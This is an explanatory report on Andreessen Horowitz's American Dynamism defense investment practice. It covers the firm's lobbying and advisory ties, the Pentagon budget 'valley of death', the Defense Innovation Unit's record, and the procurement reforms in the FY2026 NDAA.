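# Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism practice on Pentagon procurement and military AI

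## The American Dynamism practice and its stake in Pentagon spending

American Dynamism is an investment practice within Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the Silicon Valley venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. It buys stakes in young companies that make drones, missiles, ships, satellites and factory equipment, and many of those companies need the US government as a customer. Its partners also campaign to change how the Pentagon buys. (The Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense, has also been called the Department of War since September 2025.) They argue that the purchasing system protects a few large contractors and keeps software, autonomous machines and AI from the forces that could use them. The firm stands to make a great deal of money if the Pentagon makes the changes they want.

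### How the practice grew

The firm was investing in defense before it named its American Dynamism practice. When it announced a new hardware fund in August 2026, a16z dated its first large investment in the drone maker Skydio to 2016 and its first check to the weapons company Anduril to 2019. The founders trace their interest in defense to Netscape, the browser company they built together in the 1990s, which sold software to the Pentagon. In a16z's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, a conversation among the partners, Andreessen described how technology companies and Washington later became estranged. Horowitz saw a turning point in Google's withdrawal, after employee protests, from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Horowitz said he and Andreessen already thought the Pentagon's suppliers lagged in technology, "but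 we didn't have a plan."

The plan came with Katherine Boyle, whom David Ulevitch wanted to recruit. Ulevitch was a partner who had earlier founded the internet security company OpenDNS. According to a16z's *Katherine Boyle* page, she coined the term "American Dynamism" and cofounded the practice after working as a reporter at The Washington Post and then as an investor at General Catalyst. Ulevitch became the practice's other public voice. The August 2026 announcement still named him among those leading the practice's hardware and manufacturing investments, but by December the team list on a16z's *America is Building again* page showed Boyle and Connor Love as general partners and omitted Ulevitch.

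Boyle's first well-known intervention was a tweet in December 2021, during the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly gathering of defense officials and contractors in California. She warned that time was running out with Silicon Valley, meaning that startups would give up on defense and move to easier markets unless the Pentagon changed how it buys.

The founding essay, *Building American Dynamism* (Boyle, 2022), followed in January 2022 and is less about weapons than the practice's later reputation would suggest. It argued that technology was the one part of American life to have escaped stagnation, and that startups should therefore take on problems "from national security and public safety to housing and education." Boyle blamed regulatory capture and bad incentives for the government's slowness with software, and held that venture capitalists allocate capital better than agencies do.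 To support the last claim, she compared the roughly $1 trillion that went into US venture-backed companies over two decades with the $6 trillion spent on the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan. The comparison is weak because the United States did not fight the war for a financial return. *Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022), the launch note published the same day, listed defense as one of about nine fields, but three of the five holdings it named (Anduril, Shield AI and Skydio) sold to the military.

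Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. In *How to Win the Fight for America*, a speech to defense investors in Washington, Boyle (2023) said that the war had made her prediction "a moot point." That is a fair description, but it is awkward for the practice's argument. Boyle had argued that the Pentagon's purchasing habits would decide whether startups stayed. Startups stayed, and money poured in, well before the reforms of 2025, though investors may have been betting that reform would come.

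The practice's funds have grown since a16z's initial commitment of $500 million. The next American Dynamism fund was $600 million, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Closes $7.2 Billion in New Funds* (2024) by Cooley, the law firm that handled the round. In January 2026, *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) announced a new fund of $1.176 billion, about 8 percent of the more than $15 billion the firm had just raised. The firm can spend more than this on the practice's companies, because its much larger growth funds can also invest in them once they mature.

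The practice also holds a yearly summit in Washington, which was in its fourth edition by 2026. Axios' *American Dynamism and its defense tech descend on D.C* described founders, the head of NASA and the Pentagon's chief technology officer on stage at a hotel a few blocks from the Capitol, with the press admitted for the first time. Ulevitch told the reporter that the government no longer wanted to favor "legacy incumbents" and that much of the change came from putting people in the same room.

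### How the Pentagon pays

A *prime contractor*, such as Lockheed Martin or RTX, holds a major weapons contract directly with the government and hires subcontractors. Ulevitch blames weak price competition, cost overruns and delays on the mergers that left so few prime contractors. Newer suppliers most want a *program of record*, a purchase with its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget plan. A prototype contract pays once, while a program of record gives a company reason to expect years of orders and so to build a factory. The practice's main complaint is the gap between the two, known as the "valley of death."

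The type of contract determines who bears the risk of cost overruns. Under a *cost-plus* contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Suppose a missile should cost $100 million to develop and the agreed fee is $8 million. If the cost rises to $130 million, the government pays $138 million. Under a *fixed-price* contract for $108 million, the contractor would lose $22 million on the same overrun, but would keep $28 million if the work cost only $80 million. Venture investors tend to prefer fixed-price contracts because their companies develop products with private money and then sell them at a set price. The argument for cost-plus is that nobody can sensibly price a machine that has never been built. Boeing, for example, agreed to develop the KC-46 tanker aircraft at a fixed price and has lost more than $7 billion on it.

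Congress sets Pentagon spending in two steps. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which comes from the Armed Services committees, sets policy each year and *authorizes* spending up to certain amounts. A separate law, from the Appropriations committees, *appropriates* the money. If the NDAA authorizes $500 million for a drone and the appropriators provide $200 million, the Pentagon has $200 million to spend. A company can therefore win every rule change it asked for in the NDAA and still not get an order.

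### What the firm owns

The practice's four main defense companies are Anduril, Saronic, Shield AI and Castelion. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey and others founded in 2017, makes drones, sensors, missiles and the software that links them. Saronic builds uncrewed boats, Shield AI makes drones and software that flies aircraft without a pilot, and Castelion is developing hypersonic missiles meant to be cheap enough to buy in quantity. Boyle is a non-voting board observer at Saronic and Castelion.

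Anduril is by far the largest of these companies. Axios reported in March 2026 that it was raising around $4 billion at a $60 billion valuation, in a round led by a16z and the investment firm Thrive Capital. Saronic and Castelion were each valued in the billions. A private valuation takes the price the latest investors agreed to pay for a share of the company and applies it to the whole. These valuations depend on orders that have mostly not arrived yet, and an American weapons maker gets most of its orders from the Pentagon.

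The Pentagon has already placed some large orders. In January 2022 US Special Operations Command gave Anduril a counter-drone contract with a ceiling just under $1 billion, and in 2025 the Marine Corps chose the company for a ten-year counter-drone program worth up to $642 million. The Navy's main agreement with Saronic, also from 2025, is worth $392 million. The Pentagon can spend far less than a contract's ceiling. Even the full amounts are small beside a $60 billion valuation, and Pentagon buying has to shift much further toward new suppliers before the investors' price makes sense.

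Dependence on military spending changes companies. In an October 2026 review of Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death* in Reason, Matthew Petti quoted the venture capitalist Clayton Williams, whose drone companies had all hoped five years earlier to make deliveries for companies like Walmart but now get 90 percent of their revenue from the military.

### Lobbying, donations and former colleagues

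Most venture firms hardly lobby. In *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, Alamalhodaei (2025) found from federal disclosures that a16z spent $950,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $1.49 million in the part of 2025 reported by then. Sequoia Capital, a rival of similar standing, reported $120,000 for the same part of 2025. a16z had lobbied on the defense policy bill, among other subjects, since the third quarter of 2023.

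Later figures come from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that is hostile to the firm but works from the same kind of filings. Its July 2026 profile, *Marc Andreessen*, gives a total of $6.24 million for 2023 through 2025. If that total was calculated on the same basis as the earlier figures, the firm spent about $3.5 million in 2025, nearly twice the 2024 figure. It spent $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

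Little of this money visibly concerns weapons. The profile gives that quarter's fees for five outside lobbying firms. Only Zero Mile Strategies, which received $25,000, worked on acquisition reform. The other four received a total of $360,000, chiefly for work on AI and digital assets. Latin Times, citing a count by The New York Times, put federal political giving by the firm and its two founders at more than $115 million for the 2026 midterms, the most of any known donor bloc, and described its purpose as shaping the rules for cryptocurrency and AI. These figures offer little evidence that a16z is buying procurement reform, but they do show that the firm has unusual access to people who also decide defense matters.

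The firm also has that access through individuals. Scott Kupor, who was a managing partner at a16z for over 16 years, directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Sriram Krishnan, another former partner, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Andreessen gave millions of dollars to groups supporting Donald Trump and sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers.

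### Andreessen's seat on the Defense Policy Board

On June 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, one of 15 new members under the former trade representative Robert Lighthizer. Hegseth had dismissed the previous members in April 2025. NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026) quotes his memo as calling for "fresh thinking to drive bold changes."

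The board dates from 1985 and can only advise; it awards no contracts and controls no budget. But it reports to the secretary, the deputy secretary and the policy chief, and National Security Institute's *Thomas P. Feddo, NSI Fellow, Selected as Member of New Defense Policy* (2026) lists among the board's subjects the policy consequences of force structure and modernization (what kinds of forces and equipment the country should have). Such a board could routinely advise that the Navy needs many small uncrewed vessels as well as a few large ships, and that advice would be very good for Saronic.

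Members serve without pay, and the notice renewing the board requires their advice to be "free from conflict of interest." Those who hold no other federal post serve as special government employees and report their financial interests to ethics officials on a confidential form. A criminal statute forbids them to take part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, unless they obtain a waiver or an exemption applies. A contract award is such a matter, but broad strategy generally is not. The advice about uncrewed vessels falls between the two. It names no company, so ethics officials would have to decide whether it concerns a small enough group of firms to count.

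Full-time senior officials face stricter ethics rules than Andreessen, who can advise the Pentagon's leaders while still running the firm. Fortune (2025) noted, when Kupor was giving up a16z positions to enter government, that Cabinet appointees are often required to sell holdings that create a conflict of interest or the appearance of one.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Critics see the appointment as the last in a series of ties between the firm and the government. The firm owns weapons companies and lobbies on the law that governs weapons buying, its former partners hold federal posts, and now its cofounder advises the people who set military priorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, accepts that the arrangement is legal but objects that Andreessen's disclosure "stays sealed," so outsiders cannot compare his advice with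 his holdings. Andreessen also doesn't need to name a company to help it. An investor who learns early where the Pentagon's priorities are heading can invest accordingly, and one who can influence those priorities has an even greater advantage.

The worry predates Andreessen and extends beyond one administration. Senator Warren's office (2022) raised it with the Biden Pentagon over Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had sat on defense advisory bodies. In her letter, Warren warned that such boards can significantly influence research and procurement priorities, and she reminded the defense secretary of his legal duty to review members' interests.

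Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* counted at least eight of the 15 new members with close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments, and noted that Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI all have Pentagon contracts. The article also acknowledges that earlier boards had similar problems. In 2003 the Center for Public Integrity found that nine of 30 members had ties to defense contractors. The share looks higher now, though the newer count also includes people who work for foreign governments. Responsible Statecraft was writing within days of the announcement and could not point to any decision that Andreessen had influenced, so the case against his seat is about the influence it could give him.

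The firm generally answers suspicion about its motives by saying it has never hidden them. Boyle told her 2023 audience that backing America was neither a marketing gimmick nor charity "but a strategy," and added, "We're in the business of value creation." Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that the firm's mission culminates in the American government adopting the technologies it funds. a16z's *American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026) promised founders a team that would "connect capital, policy, and procurement," which is close to what the critics allege. In the firm's view, its interests align with the country's because the companies it backs make money only if they supply something the military needs.

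This disclosure answers any charge of concealment, but it does much less to resolve the conflict of interest. A declared interest can bias advice as easily as a secret one, and the Pentagon has repeatedly bought things it did not need from companies that made good profits on them.

Still, an advocate's stake in the outcome doesn't make his claims false, though it does affect which facts he presents and how generously he describes them. Whether a startup waits two years for a budget line is a matter of record, whoever complains about it. Excluding everyone with an interest would also leave hardly anyone who knows the system. Lockheed Martin, for example, typically reports spending more than $10 million a year on federal lobbying.

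The summit statement cites Anduril winning its first program of record in three years as evidence that new suppliers can now break into government quickly. The date fits the surveillance towers that Customs and Border Protection adopted as a program of record in 2020. That agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the quick award probably did not come from the Pentagon. The statement also warns that the United States once led in 60 of 64 critical technologies and that China now leads in 57. Those figures match a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which ranks countries by their share of highly cited research papers. The figures are real and worrying, but a lead in published research does not establish a lead in fielded weapons.

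## The valley of death and the Defense Innovation Unit

A startup can build what a military unit asked for, pass every test and still find that nobody there has money to order it. The Pentagon pays for prototypes and finished products from different accounts, and it plans its purchases years ahead. The American Dynamism practice treats this gap between prototype and purchase, known as the valley of death, as proof that central planning has failed. The Pentagon founded the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, and the office exists largely to help companies cross that gap.

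### How a working prototype misses the budget

The Pentagon decides what to fund through a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). In the planning phase, its leaders set priorities. In programming, each military service turns those priorities into a multi-year spending proposal, the Program Objective Memorandum. *DoW Contracting for Startups 101* (McEntush, Hay and Oliver, 2026), the practice's primer for founders, calls this proposal "a funding wishlist." In budgeting, the Pentagon turns the first year of the proposal into a request to Congress, and in execution it spends the money. The approved proposals feed a rolling five-year plan that the Pentagon updates annually.

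Congress also appropriates money for particular purposes, and officials call these categories "colors of money." Research money pays for a prototype, and procurement money buys the product in quantity. A manager with $20 million left in a research account generally can't spend it on 200 finished drones.

Suppose a startup's drone passes its final trial in April 2026. On the usual calendar, it has already missed the budget for fiscal year 2027, which starts on October 1, 2026, because the military services submitted their proposals for it in the summer of 2025. They finish their 2028 proposals around the summer of 2026, so the startup has about three months to find a sponsor inside a service who will cut something else to make room. If it finds one, the request reaches Congress in early 2027, and production money can arrive on October 1, 2027 at the earliest, 18 months after the trial. If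 it misses that summer, the earliest date moves to October 2028.

Even October 2027 is optimistic, because Congress often fails to pass a defense appropriation by the start of the fiscal year. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding and largely prevents the Pentagon from starting anything new. McEntush and colleagues count one in every budget cycle of the last five years, typically lasting two to three months and sometimes six. A startup that spends $12 million a year on 60 employees, at $200,000 each, would need $18 million to survive until October 2027 and $30 million to survive until October 2028, before buying any factory machinery.

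Companies can sometimes get funding without waiting for the normal budget cycle. Congress can add money that the Pentagon did not request, and the Pentagon can move limited sums between accounts. The Pentagon also runs a bridge fund, APFIT, that gives procurement money to products that have finished prototyping. The fund's final round for fiscal year 2026 took its total awards past $2 billion, according to GPS World's *DoD surpasses $2B in APFIT awards, debuts software capabilities*. The Air Force offers some small companies a further $3 million to $15 million if they find matching money, but the Army and Navy have no direct equivalent.

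### Central planning and the purchasing officer

The practice blames the design of the whole procurement system. Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) wrote in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* that the Pentagon had abandoned market principles for "Soviet-style central planning," with top-down five-year plans and more than 5,000 pages of regulations. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon and Senate official now at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote a history of the problem for a16z, *Partnering with Dynamic Tech Can Return the Pentagon to its Warfighting Roots* (2025). He argued that the military innovated fastest in the Second World War and the early Cold War, when it funded rival approaches at once and moved money to whichever worked. Planners replaced that system from the 1960s onward because it looked wasteful. By his account, the time needed to start a program and sign a contract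 rose from less than a year in the 1950s to about nine years.

The Soviet comparison fits the Pentagon's five-year plans and the difficulty of changing them, but little else. Soviet planners set output and prices for a whole economy, while the Pentagon is one customer deciding what to buy with public money. Any customer for submarines has to plan several years ahead. Long planning cycles do far more harm to a drone maker whose product may be obsolete in a year, and the practice has a strong case there.

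Its account of the purchasing officer is more persuasive. Smith and Ulevitch (2023), in *How the U.S. Can Rewire the Pentagon for a New Era*, argued that an official gains nothing by choosing an untested startup, whereas with an established prime contractor "no one gets fired for adhering to the status quo," even if the project runs late and over budget. The incentives really are lopsided. A startup's failure produces an audit with the official's name in it, but nobody investigates the good drone that the official never bought. (Rules on past performance and accounting make the safe choice safer still; the next section covers them.)

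Officials readily choose startups when the sums are small, so the officer's caution can't explain everything. Of the companies that had won prototype contracts through DIU by September 2023, 87 percent were nontraditional defense contractors, meaning chiefly that they had not recently done work under the government's full accounting standards. The difficulty comes later, when someone must find money for production. An officer with no budget line can't buy the product, even if he is willing to take the risk.

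### Consolidation and profits

The practice is right that few large suppliers remain. A 2022 Pentagon review of competition found that the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five, and the number of tactical missile suppliers from 13 to three. Greenwalt attributes this partly to compliance rules that drove commercial companies to sell their defense businesses, and partly to the "Last Supper" of 1993, a dinner at which Pentagon leaders told executives to expect mergers. The dinner weakens the argument that regulation caused the consolidation, because the Cold War had ended, the weapons budget was shrinking, and the Pentagon told companies there would not be enough work for all of them. Lighter rules would probably have kept more commercial firms in the defense business, but they would not have led the Pentagon to buy more weapons.

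Ulevitch and colleagues also wrote that the system "removed the profit motive for defense companies." The claim has some merit where the government sets prices based on a contractor's costs. Suppose a missile costs $1 million to make and the contractor earns 10 percent, or $100,000. If the contractor finds a way to make it for $800,000, the government's negotiators see the lower cost, and the next contract may pay only $80,000 in profit.

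The claim is wrong about the companies themselves, though. The Pentagon's April 2023 study of contract finance found the defense industry financially healthy, and healthier than before. It also found that in the 2010s contractors paid shareholders a much larger share of their revenue than in the previous decade and spent a smaller share on research and equipment. Contractors plainly still seek profit, and they have more incentive to buy back shares than to build factories. This supports the practice's separate complaint about weak competition.

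The Pentagon remains the customer under any reform. An American company can't sell an anti-ship missile to the public, and it needs the government's permission to sell one abroad. Greenwalt himself calls the Pentagon a "monopsonist," a buyer with no rivals. New rules can bring in more sellers and make them compete on price, which would be a real gain. But if the Pentagon decides it wants 100 missiles a year, the industry will build about 100, because there is no second customer whose orders could show that the number was too low.

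### How long the munitions would last

In September 2025 Ulevitch and colleagues warned that in a war with a comparable power "some key munitions would run out in a week." They gave no source, but the most likely one is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that published the results of a series of wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in January 2023. In those games the United States used up all of its roughly 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles within the first week.

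In 2026 the practice estimated that inventories would last longer, three to four weeks. This is compatible with the first warning, which concerned "some key munitions" rather than inventories in general. The longer figure may come from the same war games, in which US forces fired about 5,000 long-range missiles in roughly three weeks. Both figures depend on the scenario, and neither means that US forces would run out of weapons entirely.

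The shortage is real, but it is weak evidence against five-year planning itself. Lockheed Martin was already making the anti-ship missile under a regular program, but the Pentagon bought too few each year because it preferred to spend the money on ships and aircraft. A cheaper missile from a startup might change that calculation, as Castelion's investors hope, but someone would still have to decide to buy it in quantity.

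### From a military problem to a production contract

A military service or command brings DIU a problem, and DIU staff check whether commercial companies already sell something that could solve it. They then post a short public description of the problem and leave the design to industry. Companies have about ten days to reply, typically in no more than five pages or 15 slides, and DIU invites those with the best replies to pitch. It asks the strongest for a full proposal and negotiates a prototype agreement, aiming to sign within 60 to 90 days. The prototype should take 12 to 24 months.

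The agreement is called an *other transaction* and is generally exempt from federal procurement regulations. If DIU awarded the agreement competitively and the prototype works, the Pentagon may give the same company a production contract without another competition.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set out these stages in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). Every stage after the initial study of the problem has an expected duration except the last, the move to production. DIU controls the contest and the prototype, but it depends on a military service to buy the result. Its partners also supplied more than 90 percent of the money for the prototypes.

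One Navy project shows how long the last stage can take. In 2019, two companies finished prototypes of a small underwater drone for finding mines, and one of them got its production contract in 2023. The contract was worth up to $350 million, the largest to come from DIU's work at that point, according to Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024). The winning drone came from Hydroid, which had been bought in 2020 by Huntington Ingalls Industries, a shipbuilder and one of the Navy's biggest contractors. Few startups can wait four years for an order the way a large parent company can.

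### The firm's support for DIU

Andreessen Horowitz has had an interest in DIU almost from the start. In 2017 DIU listed the firm among the backers of companies it had funded (sUAS News, *DIUx announces $184M awarded across 61 contracts, hits key DoD milestone*, 2017). Shield AI and Skydio later won prototype agreements through DIU. In a memo on fiscal year 2022, DIU named Anduril as the largest example of a company that went on to win other Pentagon work, at $968 million. That figure matches the ceiling of Anduril's counter-drone contract with Special Operations Command, so the company may receive less.

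In April 2023 Ulevitch and Porter Smith, who had earlier done research for DIU, complained that DIU was far too small. By their count, it spent $1.3 billion in 2022 on moving prototypes into production and a little over $200 million on the prototypes themselves, together less than one percent of the Pentagon's budget. Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report FY 2022* (2023), however, gives $1.3 billion as the combined ceiling of 17 production contracts, the most that other government agencies could spend over the contracts' full terms. Prototype awards did come to $204.8 million, about 0.03 percent of a defense budget of roughly $740 billion. Including the contract ceilings raises the share to only 0.2 percent, so their complaint holds even though they overstated DIU's spending.

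The firm signed neither of the main industry letters that year. In June 2023, 13 investors and executives wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asking him to give DIU more staff and money and to create a $250 million pilot fund for technology proven in military exercises. The heads of Anduril and Applied Intuition, both a16z companies, signed. In October the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, asked Congress to keep more than $1 billion for DIU in the 2024 budget. Anduril, Applied Intuition, Saronic and Castelion were among the signatories. Andreessen Horowitz's absence from the letters is probably weak evidence of its views, given what the companies it had invested in were asking for. Congress came close to the requested sum, with about $983 million available to DIU and its components for 2024, up from $185 million the year before.

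The firm showed its support in person instead. At its January 2024 summit, Boyle spoke on a panel with DIU's director, Doug Beck, and the cofounders Brian Schimpf of Anduril and Brandon Tseng of Shield AI. a16z later released the session as a podcast. The deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, gave a keynote at the same event (Hicks and Weinberger, 2024, *Inside the Department of Defense and its Vision for the Future*). A government official can learn a lot from such a panel, but everyone else on this one stood to gain from a larger DIU.

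### What DIU has achieved

DIU counts a *transition* when a prototype succeeds and leads to a production or service contract with a government agency. The table combines figures from DIU's annual reports, including the *FY 2023 Annual Report*, with those Beck gave a House subcommittee in May 2025 in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*.

| Fiscal year | New prototype contracts | Their value | Transitions | Cumulative transition rate |
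|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | $204.8 million | 17 | 47% |
| 2023 | 90 | $298 million | 10 | 51% |
| 2024 | 81 | $403.8 million | 13 | 56% |

DIU's 51 percent rate covers only projects in which at least one company had finished its prototype. By September 2023, DIU had signed 450 prototype agreements and 62 had led to production, or about 14 percent. The 51 percent figure is a fairer measure, since many of the 450 agreements were still under way and DIU often pays several rivals to work on the same problem. But it does not mean that half of DIU's contractors get a production deal.

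DIU's definition of a transition also includes modest outcomes, such as a listing on a government purchasing schedule, which lets agencies buy a product but doesn't commit any of them to buying it. Only 16 of the 52 transitions up to September 2022 had become part of a program of record, which is the more useful count for a company deciding whether to build a factory.

Some prototypes don't work, cost too much or lose to a better rival. If every DIU prototype reached production, the office would be choosing products the services could have bought without its help. DIU officials told GAO that a rate of about half reflected a reasonable amount of risk. They also said that some prototypes work but stall because the program office can't secure long-term funding. Only these prototypes are properly in the valley of death. DIU's published totals don't separate them from the prototypes that failed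 for other reasons, so nobody can tell from the totals how many good products failed for lack of funding. The practice tends to write as if nearly all the prototypes that didn't reach production were good.

GAO's main criticism was that DIU could not tell whether it was succeeding. Three of the five performance goals DIU had used until 2023, including the one for transitions, lacked a measurable target and deadline. DIU mostly missed its target for speed, with 85 percent of its awards taking longer than 90 days and an average of about 172 days. In 2023 it adopted a new strategy aimed at the military's most critical needs. It planned to set goals for the strategy by February 2024 but had not done so by that September. DIU accepted GAO's recommendations.

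In a separate review, GAO found that the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototypes and $2 billion to production through other transactions in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon does not track how many prototypes led to ordinary production contracts, so the size of the valley of death is unknown across the department, not only at DIU.

### DIU under new leadership

Doug Beck resigned as head of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in August 2025, and DIU declined to explain why (Albon, 2025, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, served as acting director until Owen West took over, according to DefenseScoop. In January 2026, DIU announced West's appointment and its own new status as a "field activity," a more permanent kind of Pentagon agency (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026).

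DIU's place in the hierarchy is a little ambiguous. Its director has reported directly to the defense secretary since 2023, an arrangement Congress wrote into law that December. But in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, West (2026) told the same House subcommittee that DIU now follows the strategic direction of the chief technology officer. He also called technology in the hands of troops "the only measure of transition that matters," a stricter test than his predecessors had used and one that a listing on a purchasing schedule would fail.

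West cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three, centered on drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that link many sensors to many weapons). In October 2026 he took leave to run the Pentagon's new portfolio for unmanned systems. His deputy Travis Metz, a former venture capital investor, became acting director (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*). Metz is the fourth person to lead DIU in 14 months, which is a lot of turnover for an office whose companies need long-term sponsors.

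### Startups' share and the second valley

Startups received 1.3 percent of the money the Pentagon committed to contracts in 2025, up from 0.6 percent the year before. That is still only about $6 billion of roughly $450 billion in contract spending, spread over companies that investors value at many times that amount. The 2025 reforms can't explain much of the rise, because the Pentagon announced its overhaul in November and Congress passed its own changes in December. The startups' share was already growing under the old rules, though slowly enough that the practice can fairly call those rules an obstacle.

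A company can still lose its funding after winning a production contract. Brian Katz, who works for a defense startup, describes a "second valley" between a company's first production and stable long-term funding. His employer would benefit from steadier orders, but the budget calendar does create the danger he describes. One-time money often funds the first production order. When it runs out, the company has a factory and trained workers, but the military service may have no budget line for more units, spare parts or training.

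The Pentagon's largest current drone purchase could leave companies in the valley of death. The Drone Dominance Program, which began in February 2026, makes companies compete in four rounds, with military operators judging the drones and the price falling each round. West told Congress in May that the program would provide $1.1 billion over the next 18 months. The funding came from a special 2025 budget law, outside the yearly appropriations, which is why the program could move quickly. The money should be spent by about the end of 2027. A company that wins its first order in late 2026 will have missed the services' budget proposals for fiscal year 2028. Unless a service has already planned to buy drones like that company's, regular funding can't begin before October 2028.

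The obvious remedy is a place in the Pentagon's five-year budget plan, which the practice's primer tells founders to seek. But once a startup has its own protected budget line, it will want to keep it, just as incumbents do. Smith and Ulevitch complained of old programs "kept on life-support for far too long," but a drone maker that needs orders for its factory would have good reason to lobby for the same treatment.

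## The five procurement reforms and what Congress enacted

Andreessen Horowitz launched the Dynamic Tech Defense Reform Initiative on September 15, 2025. Ulevitch and colleagues asked Congress for five changes in that year's defense policy law, the FY26 NDAA. They wanted the Pentagon to buy commercial products first, manage related programs as portfolios and stop favoring bidders for their past government work. They also wanted better incentives for purchasing officers and a broader definition of nontraditional contractors, which are exempt from some accounting and audit rules. That December, Congress enacted provisions on all five subjects but left out the requirement to buy commercial products first and the broader contractor definition. The firm is still asking for both.

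### The initiative and the two bills behind it

The initiative's web page collects essays, interviews and testimony, some from executives of companies the firm backs. Dino Mavrookas, Saronic's chief executive, contributed an essay, and Anduril's Brian Schimpf and Chris Brose also appear. Other contributors include Greenwalt and Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee.

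Two weeks after the launch, Boyle and Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican on Wicker's committee, published the Fox News article *US could lose next major war due to Pentagon’s ‘broken’ acquisition system* (Sheehy and Boyle, 2025). They wrote that the Pentagon takes almost 12 years to deliver the first version of a new weapon. They were kinder to the prime contractors than the practice usually is, writing that "they are what the Pentagon has made them."

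Congress was already considering most of the ideas before the initiative began. In December 2024, Wicker had introduced the FoRGED Act (Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense), which proposed portfolio managers and exemptions for nontraditional contractors. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, followed in June 2025 with the SPEED Act (Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery), which dealt more with accounting thresholds and pricing. *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms* (Shane, 2025) reported that both armed services committees had approved their drafts of the NDAA by mid-July.

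The initiative's contributors preferred the Senate's version. In *FORGED Can Strengthen National Security When DoD and Congress Move Together*, Robbins (2025) called SPEED "an important step" but FoRGED "a more complete solution." Michael Robbins heads the trade association for uncrewed vehicles and was writing for an industry that sells the drones in question. The firm may have helped to keep some provisions alive during the final negotiations, but it did not originate them.

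President Trump signed the FY2026 NDAA on December 18, 2025, after the House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate passed it 77 to 20 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*). *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025) found that many FoRGED and SPEED provisions survived but "were blunted."

### Commercial first

Federal law has preferred commercial products since 1994. Officials must buy them "to the maximum extent practicable," and an official who wants a custom system can usually explain why a commercial one won't do. The firm wanted a firmer rule. Section 824 of the Senate's FY26 bill would have required the Pentagon to buy commercial products by commercial procedures unless it needed a defense-specific system. Congress dropped it. (The enacted law also has a Section 824, but it concerns past performance.)

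Readers of the enacted law disagree about how much Section 1822, the replacement provision, changes. Field thinks it effectively makes commercial buying the starting point, because officials need senior-level documentation before they choose a non-commercial vendor. *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes a smaller change that extends an existing preference for commercial buying beyond officials to contractors and subcontractors. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* describes much the same change and notes that the section still contains the words "maximum extent practicable."

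a16z's *Defense Acquisition Reform* claims that nearly all the core commercial-first provisions became law, but concedes that Congress "did not shift procurement language explicitly in favor of commercial technology acquisition." That shift was the firm's main request. The more tangible gain is Section 1823, which widens the use of *commercial solutions openings*, the kind of contest DIU runs, and allows production contracts to follow from them, in some cases without another competition.

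The main objection is that many military products have no commercial market. The Pentagon can judge the price of a laptop by what other buyers pay, but nobody outside government buys hypersonic missiles. Classifying a missile as commercial would free the seller from disclosing its costs without giving the Pentagon a market price to use instead.

### What NASA proved

Ulevitch and colleagues defended commercial first with a single precedent: "As NASA proved, requiring commercial solutions cuts costs, boosts efficiency, and drives innovation." The best evidence for this claim is SpaceX's cargo program. Starting in 2006, NASA paid SpaceX about $396 million in fixed sums for reaching development milestones, while the company also put in its own money. NASA later estimated that developing the Falcon 9 rocket in the agency's traditional way would have cost nearly $4 billion. SpaceX spent about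 $300 million on the rocket, or $390 million including its smaller predecessor. The cargo capsule reached the International Space Station in 2012, and NASA has bought deliveries ever since.

Fixed-price contracts can also leave the contractor with large losses, as Boeing's Starliner shows. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts for capsules to carry astronauts, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing flew its first in 2024, but the capsule's thrusters malfunctioned and NASA brought it home empty. The two astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. By early 2025 Boeing had lost more than $2 billion on the program.

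Starliner only partly undercuts the firm's argument, because Boeing's shareholders bore most of the overrun and the government had a second supplier. But a fixed price did not make Boeing efficient, and NASA would have been in serious trouble if it had picked Boeing alone. Contrary to the firm's description, NASA paid companies to develop vehicles that did not yet exist. SpaceX could also spread the cost of its rocket over private satellite launches, while a maker of cheap cruise missiles has no such customers. The NASA record is a good argument for the Pentagon to fund two competitors at fixed prices where the technology is reasonably mature, but a weaker argument for a general mandate.

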